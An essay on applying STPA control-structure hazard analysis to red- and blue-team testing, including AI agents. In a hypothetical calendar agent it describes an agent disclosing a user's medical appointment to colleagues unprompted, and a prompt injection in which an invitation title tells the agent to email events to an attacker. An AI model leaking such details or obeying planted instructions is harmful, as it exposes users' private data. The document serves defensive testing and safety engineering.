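# Hazard analysis for red teams and blue teams: using control-structure models to direct adversarial testing

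## Red teams, blue teams and hazard analysis

A red team plays the attacker and tries to make a system cause harm. A blue team designs and runs the system's defences. Armies, companies and government agencies use both to find weaknesses before a real adversary does, and in the past few years AI developers have also used red teams to test their models. Hazard analysis comes from engineering, where designers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices use it to work out, ideally before they build anything, how a system could injure someone or fail at its task.

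Red teaming and blue teaming share an aim but developed mostly separately. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, gives both teams a document to work from. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what in the system and what feedback each controller receives, then identifies which commands would cause harm, and when. The red team tries to cause these harmful commands, while the blue team has to make them impossible or at least difficult to cause.

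### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian table-top war game created by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The paper dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran similar simulations for the US government, with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue.

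Red teams later took on a broader role. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units to guard against groupthink, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge a plan's assumptions before it was carried out. Israeli intelligence had founded a unit with a similar brief after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Before that war, its analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat.

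The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. After 2001 these exercises expanded beyond technical attacks to include physical break-ins and the deception of staff. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a mature engagement runs. The red team and the system's owner first agree rules of engagement, which set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the actions that are prohibited and how findings will reach the people who need them. The red team then scans the system, looks for vulnerabilities, exploits them, reports its findings and works with the owner on repairs. In some organisations the red and blue teams work together throughout, which practitioners call purple teaming.

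AI red-teaming is much newer. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. When the target is a language model, people or programs usually ask it questions to try to get incorrect or harmful answers.

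The meaning of "red teaming" is not settled. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked exactly what the term covers and how it relates to the practice as first conceived. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes red teaming as fairly well understood in cybersecurity but fuzzier in AI. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats it as a branch of software testing and defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, without mentioning an attacker.

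### The complaint about testing only the model

Two of these works, the papers by Sinha and colleagues and by Majumdar and colleagues, criticize AI red teams more sharply for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it, including the harm that system can do in the world. A model usually runs inside a larger system, such as a chatbot, a self-driving car or a software agent, which may contain other models and has many layers of conventional software. An attacker has no reason to care which layer fails. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), conclude that a team that tests only the AI, or only the software, does not imitate an adversary at all.

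Their main evidence is a literature review, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, which an overlapping group of researchers published through the SEI in the same year. The reviewers recorded which stages of an engagement were mentioned in each of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper mentioned an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. No AI paper mentioned agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, scanning, vulnerability analysis, or exploiting conventional software.

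These numbers count only what papers mention. An academic who has found a new way to make a chatbot misbehave has little reason to write about scoping meetings, and a commercial team that tested a whole product may publish nothing. The score of 99 out of 99 also suggests that AI papers were unlikely to be included unless they described an attack on a model. The review is convincing evidence that the two literatures barely overlap, but weaker evidence of what red teams inside companies do.

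Part of the argument that Sinha and colleagues build on the review does not depend on it. They relay a criticism that researchers studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety policies) often don't check whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search, and put small gains in success rate ahead of measuring the damage that would follow. They also note that some weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, for over a decade and have made little progress against them. If the model will remain vulnerable, a defender has to put safeguards around it, and someone has to test those safeguards.

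From this they conclude more generally that components that are each safe and secure can form a vulnerable system because of how the components interact, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. For the first point, they cite work on STPA-SafeSec, a joint safety and security analysis derived from STPA.

Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar verdict through a historical argument, without reporting an experiment. They argue that red-teaming began as a critical examination of plans, and that AI companies have narrowed it to attacks on something they have already built. They propose red-teaming both the model and the whole system. System-level red-teaming would cover seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the idea stage, for example, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and make the stakeholders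 state what the system must never do. For software agents, they want testers to map the feedback loops between the agent and its users, other agents and its environment. They concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer directly to systems that behave probabilistically.

At least one large industrial team does not look narrowly at models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from Microsoft's experience with more than a hundred products. The first is to understand what the system can do and where people will apply it. The second is that breaking an AI system does not require computing gradients, a mathematical method that uses a model's internals and features in much academic work. Majumdar and colleagues cite the paper to support their complaint that many current approaches look too narrowly at models.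 The citation is fair, since a team can start from the system and still report that others do not.

The complaint is plausible, though better supported for published research than for practice. But the advice to test the whole system also needs a procedure. A system has far more parts and interactions than a model on its own, so a red team needs some way to decide which to attack. Majumdar and colleagues leave frameworks for mapping interactions across components to future work, but safety engineers have had such a framework for some time.

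### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis start by dividing the system into parts. Engineers estimate how often each component will fail and combine the estimates, or they trace a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a metal tank until it bursts and fragments hit someone. They then prevent accidents by improving components, adding spares, or putting a barrier somewhere along the chain. These methods work well for machines whose parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together.

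In a handbook for users of STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents in which no component failed. One happened on the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as designed, so it disabled the rental cars when a ferry carried them with their engines off. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

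Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents that covers such cases, called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Its central idea is that losses come from inadequate control, of which a broken part is only one possible cause. A controller is any person, organisation, program or model that issues commands to something else. It chooses its commands based on a picture of that thing's state, which it updates from feedback. The anti-theft device had feedback on whether the car was moving and whether the engine was running. Its designers had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen, but a car on a ferry also moves with its engine off.

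In this theory, safety is a property of the whole system and arises from how its parts interact, so someone or something has to keep those interactions within limits. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an example. If each airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might converge on Heathrow at five in the afternoon, even if every aircraft was working properly. Air traffic control exists to enforce a minimum distance between aircraft, a constraint that no single airline could enforce by itself.

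STPA, the method that applies STAMP, distinguishes losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, such as an injury, leaked data or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. On the ferries, the loss was the stoppage, and the hazard was having cars on deck that would not start. Two such cars at the front of a full boat would have trapped everyone behind them, though at the back of a half-empty boat they might have delayed only their own drivers. The analyst calls the state a hazard in both cases because the designers can do something about the cars but cannot control how full the boat will be.

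The method has four steps. First, the analyst agrees with the stakeholders on which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. Third, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions by asking, for each command, in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard if it were given, not given, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong duration. Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a safe command could go wrong after it is issued.

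Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes the older techniques found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and took less time and money. They advocate the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details, so the claim warrants some caution until an independent comparison supports it. No comparison is needed to show that an analysis which looks only for failures will miss cases like the ferries.

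### From accidents to attacks

Someone who wanted to stop the ferries could have done so deliberately by booking a dozen of those rental cars onto one sailing and doing nothing more. He would not have needed to break a lock or write malicious code, and a search of the ferry company's computers for vulnerabilities would have found nothing. The saboteur would be exploiting the same flaw that the accident exposed, so one repair would prevent both.

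Young and Leveson (2013) built a security method, STPA-Sec, on this observation in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Leveson started from the view that security and safety specialists both try to prevent losses but had shared few of their recent advances with each other. Security analysts typically treat the threat as the cause of the loss. Young and Leveson direct them to the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable before any threat exploited it.

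An STPA-Sec analyst starts from the losses, which are few, and derives the hazards from them, then the unsafe control actions, then the scenarios. Every entry on a later list traces back to one on an earlier list, so a reviewer can look for gaps, although nobody can prove that there are none. Much security work instead starts with a list of possible attackers, their motives, abilities and likely targets, and then places barriers such as firewalls and encryption along their probable routes. That list is long and keeps changing, and the defence is only as good as the guesses in it. Preparing for the most capable attacker does not automatically cover the rest, since a mistake in a requirement or an operating procedure can let in somebody with no special skill.

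The first three steps are the same as in STPA. In the fourth, the analyst adds deliberate acts to the possible causes. For example, a gun crew might fire on a friendly aircraft because it believes the aircraft is hostile. The signal that identifies the aircraft may have dropped out, or an enemy may have sent a false one. The unsafe command and the mistaken belief are the same in both cases, so an analyst who asks how the crew could come to hold that belief will have both causes on one list. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, later proposed a single definition to cover safety and security, and concluded from it that security specialists should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

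In early 2014, the case for STPA-Sec still rested on this reasoning and some encouraging case studies. A formal comparison with real red teams using established techniques was due to be finished that spring.

### Does intent change the analysis?

Security specialists object that an analysis made for accidents will dismiss as a freak coincidence exactly the situation that an attacker would arrange. An accident needs bad luck, but an attacker can wait to strike until the night guard is off sick and the backup system is down for repair.

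The objection is strong against methods that rely on probability. Leveson and Thomas note that an engineer can assign a probability to a failure only if the failure is random, and that software and human failures are not. An attacker's actions are the least random of all. Suppose that two safeguards each fail independently on one day in a thousand. Both will fail on one day in a million, which a designer may reasonably accept, but that figure is worthless if someone can switch both off on the same day.

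STPA uses no such probability. The worst-case clause in its definition of a hazard requires the analyst to assume from the start that the guard is ill and the backup is down, however unlikely that is. Unlikely combinations therefore stay on the list, whether chance or an adversary would cause them. *SAFE and Secure* sets out a different hazard analysis based on a related principle. The analyst separates an error's immediate effect on a component from the error's cause, and so can handle faults and adversaries within one scheme. The fact that two methods share this approach does not prove it right, but it suggests that the idea is not peculiar to STAMP.

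The reply is limited because worst-case conditions describe only a system's surroundings at a given moment. An attacker can also forge feedback, trigger several causes in sequence, study how the defenders react and return a week later with a different attack. These actions appear in the analysis only if someone writes them into the scenarios, which is why STPA-Sec needs its altered fourth step and cannot simply reuse the safety team's results.

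Assuming the worst case also does not help a red team decide where to begin. If every hazard counts regardless of its likelihood, a team with two weeks and a long list has no basis for ranking them. Sinha and colleagues recommend what cyber red teams already do, which is to profile likely attackers using intelligence about real ones and weigh the damage each vulnerability could do against the chance that anyone will exploit it. Young and Leveson would have the analyst leave attackers until late. A team can follow both recommendations if it identifies losses first and later uses attacker profiles to choose among the scenarios it already has. A team that starts with attacker profiles risks leaving out every loss that its chosen attacker had no reason to want.

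## The control structure: who commands what

After defining the losses and hazards, the analyst draws the control structure, a hierarchy of feedback loops that all have the same parts.

### Once round a loop

The upper box of a loop is the controller. The lower box is the controlled process, which can be an engine, a database, a person or another controller. Arrows pointing down are control actions, or commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback about the process.

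The controller also contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's set of beliefs about the process, and it can also include beliefs about the surroundings. The control algorithm is the procedure for choosing a command based on those beliefs. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call these the mental model and decision-making. "Belief" does not imply a mind here, since a simple program's process model may be a single stored value.

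*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial by the handbook's co-author, illustrates the control loop with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The controlled process was the descending spacecraft with its engines, and the controller was a computer that had to shut the engines down at touchdown. The computer received feedback from sensors on the landing legs. During the descent the legs unfolded and shook, and the sensors sent a brief signal. The computer's process model changed from "in the air" to "on the ground". Its control algorithm prescribed shutting down the engines on the ground, so it gave that command. The command would have been correct after landing, but according to Leveson and Thomas the lander was still 40 metres up. It fell and hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, even though every part had worked as its designers specified.

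Thomas also lists four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, the power to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of the process. The lander's computer had a goal and could affect the engines, but it could not distinguish a touchdown from a shaking leg. On the next slide, Thomas marks all four conditions as potential targets for an adversary.

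In a full diagram, components with more authority appear higher. Air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the autopilot, and the autopilot is above the aircraft's moving parts. The crew and the autopilot are therefore each both a controller of the level below and a controlled process for the level above. Communication between equals, which is neither command nor feedback, runs horizontally.

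Beginners often confuse authority with influence. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but cannot give it orders, so the declaration is feedback and its arrow points up. Leveson and Thomas distinguish authority from influence by purpose and responsibility. A controller gives commands to achieve a goal and usually supervises whatever it commands. A sensor that reports a high temperature may cause a fan to start, but the sensor has no goal. A command arrow means only that the design includes some way to send the command, not that the command will be obeyed. Pilots, for example, sometimes refuse an instruction for good reasons.

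### How it differs from a network map, a data-flow diagram and an attack tree

Security teams already draw their systems in several ways, and a control structure replaces none of those drawings.

A network map shows how machines are connected, and so what a red team can reach from where, but it does not show which machine may command which. The control structure does show this, but it omits the equipment that carries the commands. A single arrow from a remote pilot to a drone may stand for a button, a program that encodes the command, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. The analyst adds these only in the fourth step, when looking for causes, so a red team that stopped at the first diagram would not know there was a satellite link to jam. The diagram also omits how close components are to each other, so it will not show that a fire in one cabinet would spread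 to the next.

A data-flow diagram shows where information comes from, which programs handle it and where it ends up. It is well suited to tracing a secret through a system, so some analysts want one alongside the control structure. But its arrows show every kind of data, so an order from a manager looks the same as a report from a thermometer.

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into the steps that would achieve it. The closest equivalent in safety engineering is the fault tree, which does the same for a failure. Thomas objects that the chain-of-events model behind fault trees treats each event as simply true or false, allows effects in only one direction, and cannot represent loops or what a decision-maker believed. Much of this applies to attack trees too, because they have the same structure. But an attack tree can show which steps must all succeed, which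 a control structure cannot. The two methods complement each other reasonably well, because the control structure helps a team find goals it had not thought of and the attack tree helps it plan how to reach one.

### The calendar agent as a control structure

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple software agent, meaning a language model that can call other programs, known as tools. Each time the user edits a calendar, the agent looks for clashes and resolves them. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

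In the example, the user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. Without any attacker involved, the agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the steps of STPA to this agent but do not draw a control structure, so the one here is an illustration based on their account. The user is at the top, followed by the language model, then the three tools, and finally the stored calendar and the mail service. Bob and the other attendees are to one side. An email may well influence them, but the agent has no authority over them.

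| Controller | What it commands | Feedback it receives | What it must believe correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The model, by editing the calendar and by approving or refusing a change | The proposed change, the calendar | What the agent will do after approval, whom it will email and what it will write |
| Language model | The three tools | The list of events, the result of each call | Which events clash, which can move, who attends, what each recipient may know, whether the last call worked |
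| `list_events` | A query to the stored calendar | The stored events | That the copy it reads is complete and current |
| `update_event` | A change to the stored calendar | Success or an error | That it has the event the model meant |
| `send_email` | The mail service | Acceptance or an error | That the address belongs to the intended person |

The first tool changes nothing in the calendar. The model calls it to obtain feedback, so it works mainly as a sensor.

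In the table, the leak comes from the model's belief about what each recipient may know. Nothing in the example marks the appointment's title as private, so the model has to infer this from the wording, and it may infer wrongly. A user who approves a new time without seeing the email may also not realise that the move comes with a message they haven't approved. Whether a particular call is unsafe depends on the circumstances, which the next step of the analysis identifies.

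### Can a learned model be a controller?

The control-structure diagram represents a language model with the same kind of box that engineers designed for pilots and brake computers. But a trained model's rules, unlike a brake computer's, were not written out by a person who can read them. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined whether STPA still works when the system contains such a model. They applied it to three systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

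One system uses linear regression to estimate the risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Another uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third is a text-to-image model that artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues studied the first system through a published paper and a meeting with a developer, the second through months of meetings with two researchers, and the third through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

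The model's place in the diagram depends on its job. The insulin program is a controller, because it decides how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and no person approves the dose. The image model is a controlled process. Artists command it with prompts, and its developers place filters around it.

If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis formula's alarm, the alarm is feedback and the doctor is at the top of the control structure. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, Rismani and colleagues place it above the doctor and treat the alarm as a command. Only the hospital's policy differs between the two cases, so a red team that tested the formula alone could not tell which control structure it belonged to.

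*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) makes the case for STPA with a question-answering system, and the same reasoning applies there. Military staff would ask the system about planning orders more than a hundred pages long. As long as it only answers questions, it is a source of information for the planners, however much they rely on it. If their commander required them to follow its answers, it would move above them in the control structure.

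The calendar agent's model is a controller by this test, since it chooses which tools to call and with what content. Calling it one goes beyond the evidence of Rismani and colleagues, who note that none of their cases involved an agentic system.

Their adaptations follow the four steps of STPA:

- In the first step they widened the losses to include social harms, such as a loss of diversity in the images. They also drew the system's boundaries around the work of building and using a model, not around the model itself. Developers had told them that they could choose data and designs but had little view of what the model learned.
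- In the second step they let a component change places between diagrams, as the sepsis formula does, and added boxes for datasets and filters. With three boundaries for each system, they ended up with nine diagrams.
- The third step needed little change, although whether a command was unsafe often depended on the social setting more than on its timing.
- In the fourth step they added scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a model can do faster than its safeguards change.

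Some of this changes the emphasis more than the method. The handbook already includes lost reputation and leaked information among its losses, and a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time among its causes. Drawing the same component in two positions is the more useful addition, because the analyst then has to ask who is really in charge.

The study is better evidence that the method can be applied to learned models than that it finds their important hazards. The lead author did the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and experts checked the hazards. The sepsis and insulin systems were still in research, so there were no accident records to compare with the results. Rismani and colleagues accept that another analyst might make different choices, and suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

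An engineer can read the stored value that records whether the aircraft has landed in a brake computer, but a language model has no such value to look up. Its beliefs and its decision procedure are both somewhere in its learned parameters and the text it is processing. When the calendar agent sends the wrong email, it may be impossible to tell whether the model wrongly believed Bob was entitled to the information or had no working rule about privacy. The analyst can still write down what must be true for an email to be safe, and a tester can check whether the model sends it when that condition is false, without either of them inspecting the model's internals.

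### Where an attacker can act on the loop

An attacker can interfere with any part of a control loop. Thomas shows this by marking possible targets on a standard diagram of what can go wrong in a loop. One version, adapted from Young, also includes malicious controllers. Invented examples involving the calendar agent illustrate each kind of attack.

The attacker might change a command on its way down. For example, the model calls `send_email` with Bob's address, and a compromised connector between the model and the mail service replaces the address with a different one. The model's beliefs and decision were both sound. The attacker might also corrupt the feedback on its way up. If a tampered `list_events` result leaves out a board meeting at three o'clock, the model will move Bob's meeting to the same time.

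The process model can be wrong even when all the feedback is accurate. Suppose an outsider joins a meeting under the display name "Dr Hale, clinic". The tool reports that name correctly, and the process model then wrongly lists this attendee as someone who may receive medical details. An attack on the decision procedure leaves the process model correct but changes how the controller acts on it. For example, someone with access to the agent's standing instructions could add a rule that every notice must state the full reason for the change.

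An attacker can also target the controlled process. If the attacker changes the calendar's sharing settings so that anyone can read it, a correct call to `update_event` will publish the user's plans. Finally, the attacker can introduce a second controller. Another scheduling program with permission to edit the calendar could move Bob's meeting back to noon each time the agent moves it to three. Each program would be resolving the clash based on the information it had, and the attendees would keep receiving contradictory emails.

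Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose what travels along the two arrows. Disclosure is easy to forget because it leaves the loop working normally. An attacker who can read the output of `list_events` already has the appointment details and does not need the agent to send anything.

The blue team needs to examine the whole control loop because the same loss can begin at several points in it. A filter that inspects each email as the model writes it might catch the medical details meant for the false Dr Hale. But it would miss an address that changed after the check, and it would have no email to inspect if the calendar itself had become public.

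### Commands hidden in the data

The diagram assumes that a controller can tell an order from a report. A brake computer can, because the two arrive through different channels in different forms, but a language model receives both as text. Doshi and colleagues point out that agents often add a tool's output to the model's input, where it can influence everything the model does afterwards.

An outsider could therefore send the user a meeting invitation whose title tells the agent to email the week's events to a certain address. In the diagram, the title is feedback from `list_events`, but the model may treat it as a command. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar real case on GitHub, where instructions planted by an attacker led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

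The analyst should keep the invitation's title as feedback and note that this channel can carry instructions. Like the pilot's emergency call, the title can trigger a response without being a command. Drawing the outsider as another controller above the model would show what can happen, but it would misstate who has authority, and the invitation is an attack because the outsider lacks that authority.

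Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, because a missing or late command overlooked in the third step turns up as missing or late feedback in the fourth. This is less reassuring here, because the dangerous message arrives on time and the problem is what the model does with it. An analyst who checks only whether the event list could be false may miss that it could contain commands.

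### The person who always says yes

Another hard case is a user who approves every request. On paper, this user is the highest controller in the system and can stop anything. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests become habituated and stop paying attention to them. Rismani and colleagues describe a similar scenario for the sepsis alarm, in which frequent false alarms lead doctors to ignore or disable it. Neither group measured the effect in its own system. Doshi and colleagues rely on earlier research, and Rismani and colleagues derived their scenario from the diagram.

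The user still meets three of Ashby's conditions for control, because they have a goal, can refuse, and receive the request. But they no longer exercise control, despite having the authority to, because their mental model doesn't change with the request's contents. They give the same answer whether the agent is asking to move a lunch or email a medical record.

A control-structure diagram doesn't show whether the user is paying attention, because the arrows are the same either way. A red team can test this by sending a long run of harmless requests followed by one the user should refuse. If the user approves it, the blue team should not count user approval as a safeguard.

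### Feedback that does not exist

Sometimes the problem is a feedback arrow missing from the control structure. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, and pilots feel this and ease off the brakes. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the missing movement was a better repair than fitting stronger pedals, which would not have corrected the excess braking.

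A network map or data-flow diagram normally shows the connections a system has, so a missing one is easy to overlook. The control structure gives the analyst a way to look for it. Leveson and Thomas start with each controller's responsibilities, then ask what information it needs to carry them out and what feedback would supply that information. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to release and reapply the brakes during a skid, so it must be able to detect the skid, which it can do from the speed of the wheels. If the design sends no wheel-speed signal to the computer, the analyst can find that gap before anyone builds the aircraft.

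In the insulin system, Rismani and colleagues found no direct feedback from the patient to the pump or to the program that sets the dose. The program depends on a glucose monitor. If a fault or tampering makes the monitor wrong, the diagram shows no way for a patient who feels faint to signal the problem to the pump or the program.

The calendar agent has the same kind of gap. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an agent can be useful because it may negotiate over email, but none of the calendar agent's three tools can read email. If Bob replies that he can't make three o'clock, the model will continue to treat the meeting as settled unless his answer also appears in the calendar. An attacker who wanted Bob to miss the meeting would not have to forge or block anything.

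## From unsafe control actions to test cases

In the third step of STPA, the analyst lists the situations in which each command in the control structure would do harm. The entries are called unsafe control actions (UCAs), and a red team can turn each one into a test.

### The parts of an unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Their main example is the computer that brakes an airliner automatically after landing. The table below breaks one of its UCAs, and an invented one for the calendar agent, into the five parts that every entry needs.

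| Part | Airliner brakes | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Automatic brake computer | Language model |
| Type | Gives the command | Gives the command |
| Control action | Brake | `send_email` |
| Context | During a normal takeoff | The message contains details private from its recipient |
| Link to a hazard | The aircraft slows down when it is too late to stop safely | Private details are on their way to someone who should not have them |

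The type identifies which of the third step's four questions applies: whether the command is unsafe when withheld, when given, when given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or when applied for the wrong duration. The duration question applies only to commands that continue over time, such as braking, and not to sending an email.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete and treat anything else as a subtype, such as braking too weakly or harder on one side than the other. An analyst who asks all four questions about a command has therefore asked about every way it could go wrong, but may still miss some of the contexts in which it could.

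Writing the context takes most of the effort. It matters because engineers would not have included a command that was unsafe in every context. The context should describe the actual state of the system, which a tester can set up and check. Beginners often write the result instead, as in "the computer brakes, resulting in a collision", which gives a tester nothing to set up. They also write what the controller believes, as in "the computer brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing". That wording assumes one cause and leaves out others, such as a programming error that triggers the brakes even when the process model is correct.

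A UCA does not always end in a loss. The pilots may notice the braking and switch the computer off in time. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep a UCA on the list even when a safeguard exists to catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard will not work. This suits a red team, which should test the safeguards too.

An unsafe control action (UCA) is different from an attack technique, a vulnerability or a component failure. Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in a meeting invitation, and the calendar agent then emails the user's medical details to Bob. Sending that email is the UCA. Planting an instruction in text that the agent will read is an attack technique. The agent also mixes instructions and tool output in one text, which is a vulnerability because the weakness exists whether or not anyone exploits it. A crashed mail server would be a component failure, but in this case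 every component is running. One technique can cause several UCAs, and a UCA can result from many different techniques or occur without an attacker.

The analyst considers failures only in the next step, as possible causes. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier tutorial with chapters by Leveson and Thomas, gives efficiency as the reason for this order. An analyst who starts from harmful commands spends no time on failures that have no harmful effect.

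### Context tables

At first, analysts wrote their UCAs by considering each command in turn and relied on experts to notice what was missing. Thomas then devised a systematic method, which he explains in the primer. When the method's developers applied it to earlier lists, they found missing entries every time.

The analyst picks one command and lists the variables that determine whether it is safe, drawing them mainly from the hazards. The analyst then makes a table of every combination of their values and marks the combinations in which giving the command would lead to a hazard. A second table marks the combinations in which not giving the command would lead to a hazard.

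Thomas uses the doors of a subway train as an example. One hazard is that the doors close on a person, so one variable is whether somebody is in the doorway. The others are whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Four variables with two values each make 16 contexts. But the table for not opening the doors needs only six rows, because in his analysis keeping the doors shut on a moving train is safe regardless of the other three variables.

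The next table applies the method to `send_email`. The example is illustrative, but it follows two requirements that Doshi and colleagues wrote for their agent. Notices about an event must leave out private information unless the user has authorised it, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees whenever it changes an event. These requirements give two hazards. The first is a leak, where a message contains details that should be kept private from its recipient. The second is that someone has received a wrong meeting time, or an attendee has not received the new one.

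| Recipient attends the event | Message contains details private from the recipient | The calendar change went through | Is sending unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a leak |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a leak and a false notice |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes, a false notice |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes, a leak |
| No | Yes | No | Yes, a leak and a false notice |
| No | No | Yes | No |
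| No | No | No | Yes, a false notice |

In six of the eight contexts, sending is unsafe because the message contains private details, the change did not go through, or both. Whether the recipient is attending does not alter the marking, since a false notice to Bob's assistant, who is not invited, may still reach Bob, but it does affect what counts as private. Doshi and colleagues specify that all details of an event are private from people who do not attend it, so a notice to the assistant is safe only if the user has cleared its contents.

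If the agent sends nothing, the table shrinks to four contexts because there is no message content to consider. Sending nothing is unsafe in one of them, where the recipient attends the event and the change went through, because the recipient will turn up at the old time.

In the first row of the table, Bob attends, the meeting has moved and the draft contains medical details. Sending the draft would leak them, but if the agent sends nothing, Bob will miss the meeting. Thomas finds a similar conflict on the train. If a fire starts while the train is moving, passengers could fall out if the doors open, but they are trapped with the fire if the doors stay shut. He looks for solutions outside the door controller, such as a passage to the next car or brakes that stop the train quickly. The calendar agent can resolve its conflict by writing Bob a different message that tells him about the move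 without the medical details. A red team should look for rows like this one, because an attacker does damage whether the agent sends the draft or a crude filter deletes it.

### What a context table can leave out

The method finds every unsafe combination of the variables in the table if the analyst marks each row correctly, but it misses any variable or value that nobody listed. The primer warns that "open" and "closed" seem to cover every state of a door until someone remembers that a door can be partly open. The calendar table has the same weakness, because neither "yes" nor "no" is right in the third column if the agent moves one meeting in a weekly series but not the rest.

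The table also marks an email as safe when it tells Bob four o'clock but the calendar shows three. A fourth column for whether the message gives the correct time would fix that and double the table to 16 contexts, with sending unsafe in 14 of them. According to the primer, engineers are less likely to omit a condition than to misjudge a row. That may be true of train doors, but a model that writes its own messages can make errors that the table has no column for.

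The rows are also harder to judge when the system being analyzed is an AI. Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA was developed for technologies where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crashing, while people often dispute the harms of AI. Whether "Moved because of a medical appointment" is a private detail depends on the user, the colleague and perhaps the country.

Analysts can fill in large tables quickly by writing rules, such as "opening the doors of a moving train always leads to a hazard", and having software apply them to every row. The software flags any rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies. Thomas reports tables with hundreds of rows filled in from a few rules.

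Other researchers have automated the steps from table to test. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) gives rules that turn each unsafe combination into a precisely worded UCA, and then into a requirement on the software. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes building a model of the controller's safe behaviour from such results and running a model checker on it, which is a program that searches for sequences of steps that would break a requirement. These sequences are the basis for test cases. A language model has no such compact description to search, but testers can still use the table as a list of situations to arrange. Researchers have used a context table this way to choose when to attack a driving assistant.

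### From an unsafe command to an attack scenario

A UCA specifies what the red team is trying to cause but not how to cause it. In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from the UCA to a loss scenario.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an autobrake that does not brake after landing. The computer may not brake because its process model still has the aircraft in the air, which could happen if no touchdown signal arrived. The analyst then has to explain the missing signal, since nobody can prevent a fault without knowing its cause. The wheels may have skimmed over a wet runway without spinning up, a crosswind may have produced conflicting signals, or a filter in the electronics may have delayed the reading.

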